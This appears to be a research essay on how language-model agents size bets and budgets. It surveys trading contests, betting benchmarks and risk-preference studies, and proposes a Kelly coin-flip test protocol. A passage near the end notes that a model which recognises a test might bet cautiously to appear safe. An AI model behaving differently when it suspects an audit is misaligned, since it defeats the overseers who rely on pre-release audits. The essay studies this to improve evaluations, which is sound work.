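These position sizes partly reflect the instructions. In early tests, the models made many small trades and lost most of their gains to fees. So Nof1 introduced leverage, encouraged fewer and larger positions, and tied each position's size to the model's confidence. Qwen usually reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, but Nof1 found that confidence seemed unrelated to trading results. Telling a model to bet more when it reports higher confidence is therefore a poor way to make it bet more when its edge is larger.

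Nof1's next season included one contest that emphasised preserving capital and another that required high leverage on every trade, according to ForkLog. Comparing the same model's positions in both could show how much instructions alone change its stakes, but Nof1 does not appear to have published this comparison.

### Thousands of agents trading cryptocurrency

A much larger experiment took place in February and March 2026. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, in which users funded 3,505 agents with real Ether, a cryptocurrency. For 21 days, the agents traded 12 memecoins, which are highly speculative tokens. All the agents ran on the same Qwen3 model. Users could write a strategy and adjust preferences, including trade size on a scale from 1 to 5, but they couldn't choose individual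 trades. The software enforced a maximum trade size.

The same group reported the results in a later paper, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026). The median account finished with 49% of its starting value, and 16% made a profit. But users withdrew 92% of the Ether they had deposited, so the overall percentage loss was much smaller than the typical agent's. A few large winners or large deposits that the agents barely traded could explain the gap.

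Position sizes alone can't explain even the typical loss, because each purchase or sale carried a 2.3% fee. An agent that moved its whole balance into a token and back 15 times would lose half of it to fees, even if prices never changed.

During testing, Barton and colleagues moved one sentence about the fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, and the share of agents' reasoning that mentioned the fee rose from 3% to 74%. Agents also invented trading rules and cited them in 57% of their decisions to sell. Changes to the prompt reduced that figure to 3%.

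The group's second experiment, from June to August 2026, provides better evidence about sizing. More than 500 agents traded perpetual futures at live prices, mostly with $10,000 of pretend money. Barton and colleagues divided 6,400 completed trades into six equal groups by how much the price had been moving beforehand.

| Group | Typical hourly price move | Median leverage | Median position | Liquidated | Median return |
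|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 0.3% | 5× | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.1% |
| Third calmest | 0.7% | 5× | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.4% |
| Most volatile | 1.8% | 5× | $5,000 | 4.3% | −1.0% |

The agents used the same leverage however volatile the price was, and they took larger positions in the more volatile markets. A Kelly bettor would usually use less leverage and take smaller positions in those markets. If a position is a multiple *f* of the bankroll, its log growth rate is roughly *mf* − *s*<sup>2</sup>*f*<sup>2</sup>/2, where *m* is the expected return and *s* is the standard deviation of returns. Growth is highest when *f* is *m*/*s*<sup>2</sup>. Price moves in the most volatile group were 5.7 times as large as in the least volatile, so the expected return would have to be about 32 times as high to justify positions of the same size. The agents had no detectable edge in any group.

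Users' settings explained much of the leverage agents used. Each step on the risk slider added about 0.4 to the leverage, and agents closely followed any leverage users specified in writing. Recent profits and losses had no comparable effect on position sizes. This is some evidence against strong loss chasing, although Barton and colleagues didn't report how each agent changed its stake after a loss.

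Calculating the risk of liquidation didn't make the agents more careful either. One version of the prompt required them to work out how far the price could move before liquidation. They did so in 45% of the turns when they opened a position, but chose the same sizes as before. Of the trades with a stated distance, 5.8% were liquidated, compared with 1.2% of the others. The calculation probably didn't cause the extra liquidations, because agents planning riskier trades may have been more likely to include it. As with the unused Kelly code in KellyBench, the agents had the calculation but didn't base their stakes on it.

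Barton and colleagues estimated that a fixed exit rule, which closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain, would improve the average result by 0.39 percentage points per trade. About 60% of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. None of the exit rules they tested made the agents profitable.

The simulation left out some trading costs and let prices move roughly twice as far before liquidation as a real exchange would, so more of these positions would probably have failed with real money.

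### What one market period can show about stakes

One market period can show how much an agent staked, how much leverage it used and whether it took smaller positions in volatile markets. It is much weaker evidence of whether the stakes were right, because that depends on an unknown edge, which a few weeks of returns barely help to estimate. A skilled trader whose average yearly profit equals one standard deviation of yearly results would be ahead after a year about 84% of the time, but after 17 days only about 59% of the time.

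Qwen's win in Alpha Arena is therefore weak evidence for large positions. Suppose six traders have no edge and independent results, and one takes positions three times as large as the others'. That trader would finish first about 35% of the time and last just as often, so someone who saw only a winning contest might wrongly credit the trader with skill.

A large number of trades doesn't fully solve the problem, because trades made on the same day depend on the same market movements. Barton and colleagues found that treating their agents' trades as independent made the margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. In one comparison, starting the same trading instructions 15 minutes earlier or later turned a $21 gain into an $88 loss. Agents with identical prompts also finished about $3,500 apart.

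An agent can make different choices in the same market situation. Barton and colleagues repeatedly showed models the same recorded market situations and required them to trade. Claude Fable 5 changed which coin it chose, or whether it bet on a rise or a fall, in 35% of the situations. Two Qwen 3.7 models did so in 90% to 95%. The changes had no measurable effect on trade quality, but they mean that a test with one account per model, such as Alpha Arena, records only one of many ways the model might have traded.

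## Designing and scoring the game for a language-model agent

A game for language models should show which betting rule a model follows and how much its stakes cost it. The protocol proposed below draws on the experiments with people and models, but nobody appears to have run it.

Each game starts with $100 and lasts 100 flips. Before every flip, the model receives the coin's chance of heads, its bankroll, the number of flips left and all its earlier bets and results. It then chooses a side and a stake. Starting with $100 instead of $25 means that a player who bets $1 and doubles the stake after each loss can lose five bets in a row and still afford the sixth, which makes the doubling easier to spot.

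| Choice | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fastest long-run growth in one version, no stated goal in another | Growth makes one betting fraction correct |
| Cap on winnings | None | With a cap, the best fraction changes during the game |
| Coin's bias | Stated | A hidden bias gives the model a good reason to bet less after a loss |
| Tools | None at first, then a calculator and code | The difference shows how many errors come from arithmetic |
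| Not betting | Allowed on any flip, but the game goes on | Zero is the right stake on a fair coin |

In the growth version, the instruction is to grow the bankroll as fast as possible over the long run, with no mention of Kelly. The version with no goal shows what the model does by default. It has no single correct stake, though betting on tails or reacting to the last flip is still an error. A third possible instruction, to finish with the most money on average, is a poor test of caution because the best strategy without a cap is to bet everything on every flip.

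Hiding the bias would make the results harder to interpret. Suppose a model starts by treating every bias as equally likely. After six heads and four tails, it should put the chance of heads at 7/12 and stake 16.7% of its bankroll. One more tail lowers the chance to 7/13 and the stake to 7.7%. The smaller stake is correct learning, but it looks like a strong reaction to a loss. *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game* describes a harder version in which the player doesn't know the bias, the cap or the number of flips. It also links to a Python version of the original game that a tester could adapt.

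The program that reads the model's answers can also distort the results. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) had copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 bet against each other. In the first run, the program could read only 36% of the bets, because the models often reached the length limit before stating one. The program substituted evenly spread bets for the rest, and these substitutes drove the changes in wealth.

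Qian fixed this by raising the limit, allowing one retry and asking for the bet at the start of the answer. The first two changes suit the coin game, but the third could make some models choose a stake before working it out. If the retry also fails, the program should record the answer as missing and never fill in a stake.

### Four coins and the same flips for everyone

The test uses four coins, because a model may remember from its training data that 20% is the answer for a 60/40 coin.

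| Chance of heads | Kelly fraction | Log growth rate at the Kelly fraction | Log growth rate at a constant 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0 | −0.0204 |
| 55% | 10% | 0.0050 | −0.0001 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.0201 | 0.0201 |
| 70% | 40% | 0.0823 | 0.0607 |

A model that always stakes 20% bets optimally on the third coin, but its bankroll shrinks on the first and stops growing on the second. A coin that lands heads 40% of the time would not add a new level of difficulty, because a model allowed to bet on tails would have a 60% chance of winning each bet. A few games with it could still reveal whether a model always bets on heads regardless of the odds.

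All models should face the same flips, just as all pairs in duplicate bridge play the same deals. A pair with bad cards can still win by losing less than others did with the same cards. One list of 100 random numbers between 0 and 1 can be used for all four coins if a flip lands heads whenever its number is below the coin's chance of heads. The fortieth flip should use the fortieth number whatever the model has bet. *Seeding for Success* (Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas, 2025) stresses that the random numbers used to run a game must be separate from those used in a player's decisions. Otherwise, a different decision could change the later flips.

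Each list should include five numbers in a row above 0.7, which produce five tails on every coin. The betting rules differ most during losing runs, and a short game might not contain a long one. Only about 15% of random lists have such a run, so the tester would need to draw lists until ten have one. Lists chosen this way contain slightly too many tails, which makes the final balances unrepresentative but doesn't affect scores that rate each stake against the coin's stated odds.

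### Why the final balance is a poor score

The final balance depends far more on luck than on small differences in skill. For a player who stakes a constant fraction *f* over *n* flips, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the final bankroll is

√*n* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) × ln((1 + *f*)/(1 − *f*))

For 300 Kelly bets on the 60/40 coin, the standard deviation of the natural log of the final bankroll is 17.3 × 0.490 × 0.405, or about 3.4. A player who is lucky by one standard deviation finishes with about 31 times the typical bankroll, and one who is equally unlucky finishes with about 1/31 of it.

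A Kelly player's expected log growth over 300 flips is 6.0, and a half-Kelly player's is 4.5. The 1.5 difference is less than half the standard deviation of the Kelly player's log growth. If the two played on separate flips, a tester would need about 50 games from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they played on the same flips, about a dozen games each would be enough. Sharing random events helps less in games that depend less on luck. Goodman and colleagues estimated that it would cut the margin of error for 1,000 games of poker from 6.2 to 3.5 percentage points, but by no more than 0.6 points in ten other games.

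Identical agents can finish with very different wealth. In one of Qian's experiments, two copies of Claude received the same information but finished with equal wealth in only two of the four markets that Qian could score. In the other two, one copy bet heavily on a different result from the other copy and never recovered. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* reports a similar problem in simulations of five agents with different attitudes to risk. Their ranges of final wealth still overlapped after 300 rounds, partly because some of the risk-seekers had been lucky.

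Poker researchers can remove much of the luck from a score. The poker program Pluribus lost money overall in an experiment against human professionals, but a correction for luck showed that it was better than they were, as Kim and Sandholm (2026) describe in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*. The correction subtracts the difference between the actual result of chance events and their average result. In the coin game, this means replacing the actual log return on each flip with *g*(*f*), the expected log growth at the chosen stake, so that the score for a flip doesn't depend on how the coin landed.

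Kim and Sandholm also warn against choosing the correction after seeing the results. When they tuned it to the Pluribus data, they could make every player appear to win by a huge margin, which is impossible because one poker player's winnings are another's losses. The coin game leaves less room for this kind of tuning because *g* follows from the stated odds, but a tester should still settle every scoring rule in advance.

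### Scoring each decision

The first score identifies the betting rule. A regression finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that best fit the model's stakes:

ln(stake) = *a* + *b* ln(bankroll) + *ck*

Here *k* is the number of consecutive losses immediately before the bet, so it is 0 after a win. The coefficient *b* measures how closely the stake follows the bankroll, and *c* measures how much the stake changes with each further loss at a given bankroll.

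| Rule | *b* | *c* | *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly on the 60/40 coin | 1 | 0 | ln 0.2 = −1.61 |
| Half Kelly on the same coin | 1 | 0 | ln 0.1 = −2.30 |
| Flat $5 | 0 | 0 | ln 5 = 1.61 |
| Doubling from $1 | 0 | ln 2 = 0.69 | 0 |
| 20% of the bankroll, raised by half after each loss | 1 | ln 1.5 = 0.41 | −1.61 |

A simpler regression could record only whether the last bet won or lost. The coefficients for the Kelly and flat players would not change. A doubling player with a large bankroll would have a *c* of about 1.16, because the stakes after a loss would include those after a second or third loss in a row.

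On a log scale, a rise from $1 to $2 is the same size as one from $50 to $100, which is why Wang and Pleimling also used one to compare gamblers' consecutive stakes. The loss-chasing score used by Lee and colleagues rises as the bankroll shrinks, even if the bettor keeps staking the same amount. Including the bankroll fixes this weakness.

Three more scores cover what the regression leaves out:

- The growth lost per bet is the best possible *g* for the coin minus *g* at the chosen stake. A stake on tails counts as a negative stake on heads.
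- The all-in rate is the share of bets that risk at least 95% of the bankroll. These bets need their own count, because losing the whole bankroll makes log growth minus infinity and would swamp any average.
- The response to edge is the slope of the betting fraction across the four coins. It is 1 for a Kelly player, 0.5 for a half-Kelly player and 0 for a model that always stakes 20%.

Atanasov and colleagues found a slope of only 0.24 in unaided people. A low slope can mean either caution or failure to notice the odds. The fair coin helps to separate the two, because a cautious half-Kelly player stakes nothing on it while a player who ignores the odds keeps betting.

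A stake of zero has no logarithm, so the tester should leave zero stakes out of the regression and count them separately. The tester can estimate the chance of ruin by simulating thousands of new games using the fitted rule and the same amount of random variation.

Grady and colleagues also scored decisions, because football results are noisy. Experts wrote a 52-point scheme to rate the quality of each betting strategy. Under this scheme, a run earned two points for fractional Kelly, one for full Kelly and none for ignoring the criterion. About 55% of the runs that scored five or less ended in ruin, compared with about 8% of those that scored 11 to 18. Some connection between low scores and ruin is unsurprising, because the scheme awards points for careful staking.

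The model's own view of its risk-taking shouldn't count towards the score. In the slot-machine study by Dubedy, GPT-4.1 rated the risk of each round from 0 to 100. When it played the poor character, it tended to give higher ratings in rounds where it bet less (a correlation of −0.41).

### Two invented records

Suppose agents A and B each play ten flips of the 60/40 coin and always bet on heads.

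| Bet | Result | Losses in a row before it | A's bankroll | A's stake | B's bankroll | B's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | 0 | $100 | $10 | $100 | $10 |
| 2 | Tails | 0 | $110 | $10 | $110 | $50 |
| 3 | Tails | 1 | $100 | $20 | $60 | $5 |
| 4 | Heads | 2 | $80 | $40 | $55 | $30 |
| 5 | Heads | 0 | $120 | $10 | $85 | $5 |
| 6 | Tails | 0 | $130 | $10 | $90 | $40 |
| 7 | Heads | 1 | $120 | $20 | $50 | $40 |
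| 8 | Tails | 0 | $140 | $10 | $90 | $10 |
| 9 | Tails | 1 | $130 | $20 | $80 | $5 |
| 10 | Heads | 2 | $110 | $30 | $75 | $75 |

The next table compares them with a Kelly player and a flat bettor on the same flips. The scatter is the standard deviation of the log stakes around the fitted rule.

| Player | Final bankroll | *b* | *c* | Scatter | Growth lost per bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | $81.54 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
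| Flat $10 | $100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Agent A | $140 | −0.19 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.009 |
| Agent B | $150 | 1.28 | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0.055, plus one all-in bet |

Agent A is a doubling player. The 95% interval for its *c* is 0.52 to 0.70, which includes the doubling value of 0.69 and excludes zero. Its *b* is much less certain, at −0.19 ± 0.46, but that interval includes 0 and excludes 1. Agent A departed from the doubling rule only on its last bet, which should have been $40.

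A's average stake is 17% of its bankroll, close to the Kelly fraction, and a constant 17% stake would lose only 0.0004 of growth per bet. A's actual stakes lose more than 20 times as much because they vary so widely. More than half of the loss comes from the fourth bet, which risked half the bankroll. If that flip had landed tails, A would have had $40 left but needed $80 for the next bet.

Agent B follows neither rule. Its *c* almost exactly matches the doubling value, but the margin of error is plus or minus 1.5, and the fitted rule explains only about 14% of the variation in its log stakes. Its stakes typically differ from that rule by a factor of about three. A tester who looked only at *c* would call B a doubling player, so the classification also needs a limit on scatter, such as 0.3, and any record above it should count as erratic. B also made an all-in bet, which had a 40% chance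 of ending its game.

Ranking the four players by final bankroll gives the reverse of the order by growth lost. Only five of these ten flips were heads, and they happened to come when A and B had made some of their largest bets.

Ten bets illustrate the method but are too few to judge a model. If a model's stakes varied randomly by about 30% around the amounts set by its rule, a game of 100 bets would measure *c* to within about 0.1.

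### Repeated games and margins of error

Models vary their answers to the same prompt, so each model should play every list at least twice. Qian could not set the temperature, which controls this variation, for Claude Opus 4.8. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise, and recommends collecting repeated answers and using paired comparisons between models.

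A null test, one of the methods in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), compares two sets of games from the same model. The scoring should show no real difference between them. It should also correctly classify scripted players that use Kelly, flat and doubling strategies before anyone uses it on a language model.

Bets within a game depend on each other, and so do games played on the same list of flips, so treating each one as separate evidence would make the margins of error too small. Grady and colleagues warned of this problem in their own significance tests, because all their runs used the same football season. To calculate margins of error, the tester should resample whole lists of flips, together with all the games played on them.

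With ten lists, four coins and two plays of 100 flips for each combination, each model must give 8,000 answers per goal. Qian's whole project cost $139 and included about 43,000 calls to Claude Opus 4.8, which works out to roughly a third of a cent per call. At that rate, the 8,000 answers would cost about $26. The actual cost would probably be several times higher, because each prompt includes a growing record of earlier bets.

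### When sensible play looks reckless

Suppose the prompt instead tells an agent to double its $100 within three flips of the 60/40 coin, and nothing less counts as success. The best first stake is half the bankroll, as it was for the player who wanted to double $25 in three flips. If the agent loses the first bet, it should bet the remaining $50, and if that bet wins, it should bet all $100 on the last flip.

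This agent's plan gives it a 64.8% chance of success, the highest possible, but it does very badly on the growth scores. It starts by betting 2.5 times the Kelly fraction, and if it loses, it bets everything, then everything again. A Kelly player cannot succeed, because even three heads in a row would bring the bankroll to only $172.80.

The scoring therefore has to match the goal in the prompt. For a target with a deadline, a tester can work backwards from the last flip, as in the exact solution of the capped game, to find the chance of success after each possible stake. The tester can then score each stake by how much it lowers that chance. Here, a first stake of $20 looks cautious but is a mistake by this measure, because it would cut the chance to 50.4% even if the agent played perfectly afterwards.

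Some experiments by Lee and colleagues used prompts that encourage a model to pursue a target. A higher rate of ruin under such a prompt than under others could come from a sensible attempt to reach the target, poor bet sizing or both. Only a score based on that target can separate these causes, so the prompt should state the target and the deadline.

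## Whether a score in the game would predict behaviour elsewhere

A model that plays the coin game well has shown that it can size bets on a coin. For its score to measure how well it avoids ruin more generally, the score would have to stay much the same when the game looks different, and models with good scores would have to run out of money less often in real work. The evidence on how stable models' choices are is mixed, and no published study appears to have tested the link to real work.

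### Models that already know the answer

A model may recognise the 60/40 coin, since Haghani and Dewey's results, Branwen's solution and the Kelly formula are all on the web. Research on another famous gamble shows that a cautious answer to a familiar problem can be weak evidence of caution elsewhere.

In the St. Petersburg game, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible flip adds $1 to the expected prize, making it infinite, but people usually offer only a small sum to play. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay. The median bid was $10 at one temperature setting and $20 at another, which looks like human caution.

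The researchers then limited the game to 20 flips, which gives it an expected prize of $21. At the setting where the median bid had been $10, 26 of the 28 models now bid the expected prize. The shorter game is worth less than the original because it leaves out the largest prizes, but at least 11 models must have offered more for it, so those models' low bids in the original game can't have come from a consistent attitude to risk. They may have come from a learned idea of what a sensible answer looks like, though Huang and colleagues could not identify the cause.

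Mentioning a budget had an even larger effect. When the prompt gave the models $100 or $10,000, 13 of the 28 offered nearly all of it for a single play, which has a 50% chance of returning only $2. In another version, the models had $10,000 and could play 100 times at a fixed price. At the lower temperature, 15 of them offered $100 per play, the most they could afford. At that price, a player would typically win back about a tenth of the money and have less than a 2% chance of breaking even. These bids make sense for someone who values every dollar equally, but not for someone trying to avoid ruin. Most of the models answered with the option to reason first switched off, so they might bid differently with it on.

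A tester can limit the role of memory in the coin game by changing the payout odds. The four coins in the proposed protocol help, but a model can still size its bets on them correctly by recalling the formula 2*p* − 1. That formula fails for a bet that wins 40% of the time and pays 2 to 1, which has the same edge as the 60/40 coin, 0.2, but a Kelly fraction of 10%. A model that applies 2*p* − 1 gets −20% and refuses the bet. One that always stakes 20% gets a log growth rate of 0.0007 per bet, compared with 0.0097 at the right stake.

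It's fine for a model to remember the Kelly formula if it also uses it in unfamiliar settings. A tester can check this by presenting the same bet as a budgeting problem. Suppose an agent has 100 computing credits to spend on experiments, and each experiment has a 60% chance of returning double the credits spent on it and a 40% chance of returning nothing. An agent that wants the fastest growth should spend 20 credits on the first experiment, just as it should stake $20 from $100 on the coin. If it stakes $20 on the coin but spends 60 credits on the experiment, its coin score reflects knowledge of a well-known puzzle. Some models may well do this, since several agents in KellyBench wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes and never used it.

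### Choices that depend on the presentation

Hiding the coin's bias would also make recall harder, but it could change how a model chooses. Ge and colleagues gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States choices between pairs of gambles. One version stated the odds, such as a 70% chance of $100. The other showed 20 or 100 past payoffs, from which the reader had to work out the odds. The researchers also varied the order of the gambles, whether they were presented as gains or losses, and the kind of explanation requested.

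The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which have extra training in working through problems, included GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Conversational models included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table covers the leading models in each group.

| | Reasoning models | Conversational models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a player who maximises expected payoff | 0.86 to 1 | Below 0.5 |
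| Effect of changing the order of the gambles | Almost none | Large |
| Effect of presenting gains as losses | Small | Large |
| Effect of replacing stated odds with past payoffs | Moderate | Large |

Smaller reasoning models with published weights also changed their choices a lot when they saw past payoffs. Asking for a one-sentence explanation usually brought a model's choices closer to those of a payoff maximiser, while asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of the improvement.

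Part of the effect of past payoffs may be reasonable. In one of Ge and colleagues' examples, a gamble with a 70% chance of paying $100 pays out in 15 of 20 trials (75%). At even money, the Kelly fraction is 40% for a 70% chance of winning and 50% for 75%, so someone who trusted the record should bet more. The experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, so its results may not hold for other choices.

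The reasoning models were consistent, but that doesn't show they would avoid ruin. A player who always maximises expected payoff bets everything on every flip of the uncapped coin, so a reasoning model could give the same answer however the tester words the question and still go broke every time.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion about advanced models. They asked 12 models 16 questions from psychology experiments, 100 times each. In one pair of questions, a person first receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. The person then imagines receiving $2,000 instead and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The possible final amounts are the same, but most people take the certain option in the first question and gamble in the second.

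On the six questions about preferences, newer and larger models gave more of these human-like answers. Claude 2 gave one and Claude 3 Opus gave four. On the ten questions about beliefs, such as those that involved estimating probabilities, newer models were more rational. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The most advanced models that Bini and colleagues tested were of the GPT-4 generation, which Ge and colleagues would probably have classed as conversational. Bini and colleagues also kept the original questions, while Ge and colleagues altered classic gambles to make memorised answers less useful. Textbooks describe how people usually answer the original questions, so a model that remembers more of these descriptions could seem more human. Bini and colleagues' results suggest that a model may estimate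 probabilities well in the coin game and still choose its stakes badly.

### Stable styles within one task

Models look more stable when only the amount of money changes. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave 50 models five tests of their attitude to risk, and repeated three of them with 10 and 100 times the money. The models' ranking at the original amounts explained 45% to 95% of the variation in their ranking at the larger amounts.

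One of these tests is close to a single round of the coin game. The model has $10 and can bet any part of it, with a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the bet and a 67% chance of losing it. The Kelly stake is about 62 cents. Mistral, a small model with published weights, bet $5.65 on average. Ouyang and colleagues then trained it on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, and its average bet fell to $1.05. When it had $100 instead of $10, the retrained model bet nothing.

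This training had nothing to do with gambling, so a coin-game score would apply only to the version of the model that took the test. The lower bets also may not show better judgement. The retrained model still bet nothing when the researchers told it to be risk-loving, which suggests that it had become less responsive to instructions about risk. Its score on a separate sentiment test also fell from 70% to 17%.

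The clearest evidence of stable styles comes from poker. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six models play no-limit Texas hold'em in 30 sessions of 100 hands, first against copies of themselves and then against each other. They measured how often each model chose to enter a hand and how often it raised before the shared cards appeared. Play varied more between models than between one model's sessions. Four of the six played much the same way against new opponents. Of the other two, GPT-5.4, already the most aggressive, entered and raised more often, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most cautious, did both less often.

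Both of these models also played the football season in KellyBench, where their apparent attitudes to risk were reversed.

| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Share of poker hands entered, against copies of itself | About 45% | About 20% |
| Average number of football bets in a season | 115 | 360 |
| Football seasons that ended in ruin | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Anyone who had used the poker results to pick the safer model would have chosen the one that went broke more often at football betting. But two models are too few to establish a pattern, and the measures differ. Entering a poker hand can cost very little, and Gemini's football losses came partly from accepting bad bets.

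Rong and colleagues also cut one player's chips from 1,000 to 500 or 100. Most models then entered fewer hands, although Gemini barely changed. This looks like an attempt to avoid ruin, but a player who keeps folding can also go broke because of the forced bets. In an ordinary game with the same forced bets, a player with 100 chips who folded every hand would run out after about 40 hands. The researchers did not report how often the models lost all their chips, so their results don't show whether this caution helped.

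### How well tests of human risk-taking agree

Psychologists have had the same difficulty with people. For *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk-taking. Nine came from behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or deciding how far to pump up a simulated balloon. The others came from questions about people's attitudes to risk or how often they did risky things, such as smoking and gambling.

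*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later combined data from 579,114 people. The table shows the average correlations between measures of the same kind. A correlation of 1 means two measures rank people identically, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Type of measure | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
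|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Self-rated attitudes | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Reported risky activities | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Frey and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.03 between behavioural tasks and reported risky activities, so people who took large risks in the laboratory were hardly more likely than others to report taking them in daily life. The same 1,507 people behaved inconsistently across the six paid tasks in *The risk elicitation puzzle* (2017), even when the researchers compared only their ranks. Ralph Hertwig, who worked on the Frey study, said in a press release on idw that behavioural tasks clearly "don't assess risk preference across situations".

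People seem to have a lasting attitude to risk. Frey and colleagues found a general factor, based mainly on what people said about themselves, that also predicted some risky activities. *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components* reports that the factor's scores had a correlation of 0.85 over six months and that every behavioural task was less stable. The coin game is a behavioural task, so these findings are a reason not to assume that it measures a general trait.

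Some of the disagreement could be noise. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated the average reliability of behavioural measures at 0.25, which means about three-quarters of the variation in scores is random error. Scores on two tasks this noisy could correlate at 0.25 at most, even if both tasks measured the same trait. A tester can reduce noise more easily with models, which can play hundreds of games without getting tired. By a standard formula, averaging 12 repetitions raises a reliability of 0.25 to 0.8.

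More repetition might still not make the results of different tasks agree. In Bagaïni and colleagues' data, reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how closely two measures agreed. The type of measure and the area of life it covered mattered much more. A very precise coin-game score could therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles a business account.

### Recognising a test

The coin game looks like a test, and a model that recognises this may bet differently than it would with a real budget. It might bet cautiously to appear safe if it suspects a safety test, or wildly if it sees only a game in which nothing depends on the result. Rong and colleagues told their poker players that the task was a benchmark simulation with no real money at stake, so that the models wouldn't refuse to play. Their results can't show how the same models would bet with money they believed to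 be real.

This problem affects far more than betting games. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists auditing models for worrying tendencies before release as one of the main ways to oversee them. An audit is less useful if the model behaves differently during it than after release.

A tester can measure the effect by keeping the odds and flips the same and changing only the description. One group of games could use play money, another could use real money, and a third could use the computing budget described earlier, in the middle of a longer job. If a model stakes the same fraction in all three, its suspicions probably matter little. Real money would be expensive without a cap, because a Kelly player who starts with $100 has about $5,050 on average after 100 flips. Starting with $1 would reduce that to about $50.

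Nobody loses real money when a model goes broke in the game, whereas Haghani and Dewey's players gave up money they could have taken home. This difference matters less for an agent than for a person, because an agent that wastes a company's budget doesn't become poorer either. Real money also didn't prevent heavy losses in Alpha Arena, where four of the six models lost more than 30% of their accounts.

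The game leaves out how bets affect other people. An agent might bet freely with play money but take care with a customer's savings, or it might treat both alike. The tester could give the bankroll an owner, such as a small charity that needs the money for rent, and see whether the agent bets less. The tester should also state in the prompt what the owner wants, since a cautious owner would want smaller bets than an ambitious one.

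### From a coin to a real budget

Even a model that ignored the presentation and took every game seriously would face a different problem with a real budget.

| | Coin game | Budget of money or computing credits |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | Stated in the prompt | The agent has to estimate it |
| Timing | One bet at a time, with an immediate result | Several commitments at once, often with delayed results |
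| After a failure | The odds stay the same | The failure may be evidence about the next attempt |
| After a success | The player can bet the winnings | The agent may not receive any more to spend |
| Who bears the loss | Nobody | The owner, and sometimes customers or others |

An agent can size every coin bet perfectly and still ruin a business by overestimating the business's chances of success. In KellyBench, Claude correctly calculated its stake on Burnley, but the bet was bad because the forecast behind it was far too optimistic.

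Overlapping bets create another risk. An agent with 100 credits might put 20 into each of five projects at once, each with a 60% chance of doubling the credits and a 40% chance of losing them. If the projects are independent, the chance of losing everything is about 1%. If they all depend on the same software and succeed or fail together, the chance is 40%, because the agent has in effect made a single all-in bet. In that case, a Kelly player would put only 4 credits into each project. The coin game offers one bet at a time, so the score doesn't measure whether a model would notice such a connection.

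Reactions to failure are also harder to judge outside the game. Doubling the stake after a losing flip is a mistake, but if a program fails because it ran out of time, doubling its time limit can be sensible. But repeated doubling still uses up credits as fast as the Martingale rule does. An agent with 100 credits that uses one on its first attempt and doubles the amount after each failure will have used 63 after six failures, leaving too few for the next attempt, which needs 64. A cautious agent might double once or twice and then look for another cause. Someone who checked only for doubling couldn't tell its first few steps from loss chasing.

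Computing credits often don't compound, since a successful run may finish part of the job without earning more credits. When they don't, the Kelly fraction doesn't apply, and the agent instead has to decide how much to spend on each part of the job and how much to keep in reserve. Ruin then means running out of credits before the job is done.

The owner may also want an agent to take more risk than a Kelly player would. Suppose a company gives each of 100 agents $100 for a single bet at 60/40 odds, and the bets are independent. If every agent bets everything, about 40 will go broke, but the company can expect its $10,000 to become $12,000 and has less than a 2% chance of ending with less than it started with. The company can accept losing that many agents' stakes because it survives, which would not be true if each $100 belonged to a different person who needed it.

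Some parts of the score seem more likely than others to predict behaviour elsewhere. An agent that bets everything on one flip for no reason may also risk the whole of other budgets, and one that ignores the coin's odds may also ignore differences between projects. The exact fraction it stakes is less likely to be predictive, because how much to stake in real work depends on estimates the game doesn't require. These are guesses that researchers could test.

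### A study to test the prediction

Researchers could score many models in the coin game, give the same models long tasks with limited budgets, and check whether the scores predict which models use up their budgets. They would need at least three kinds of task, such as running a simulated shop, betting on uncertain events and completing software projects with limited computing credits. Each budget should be set so that only some of the models use it up.

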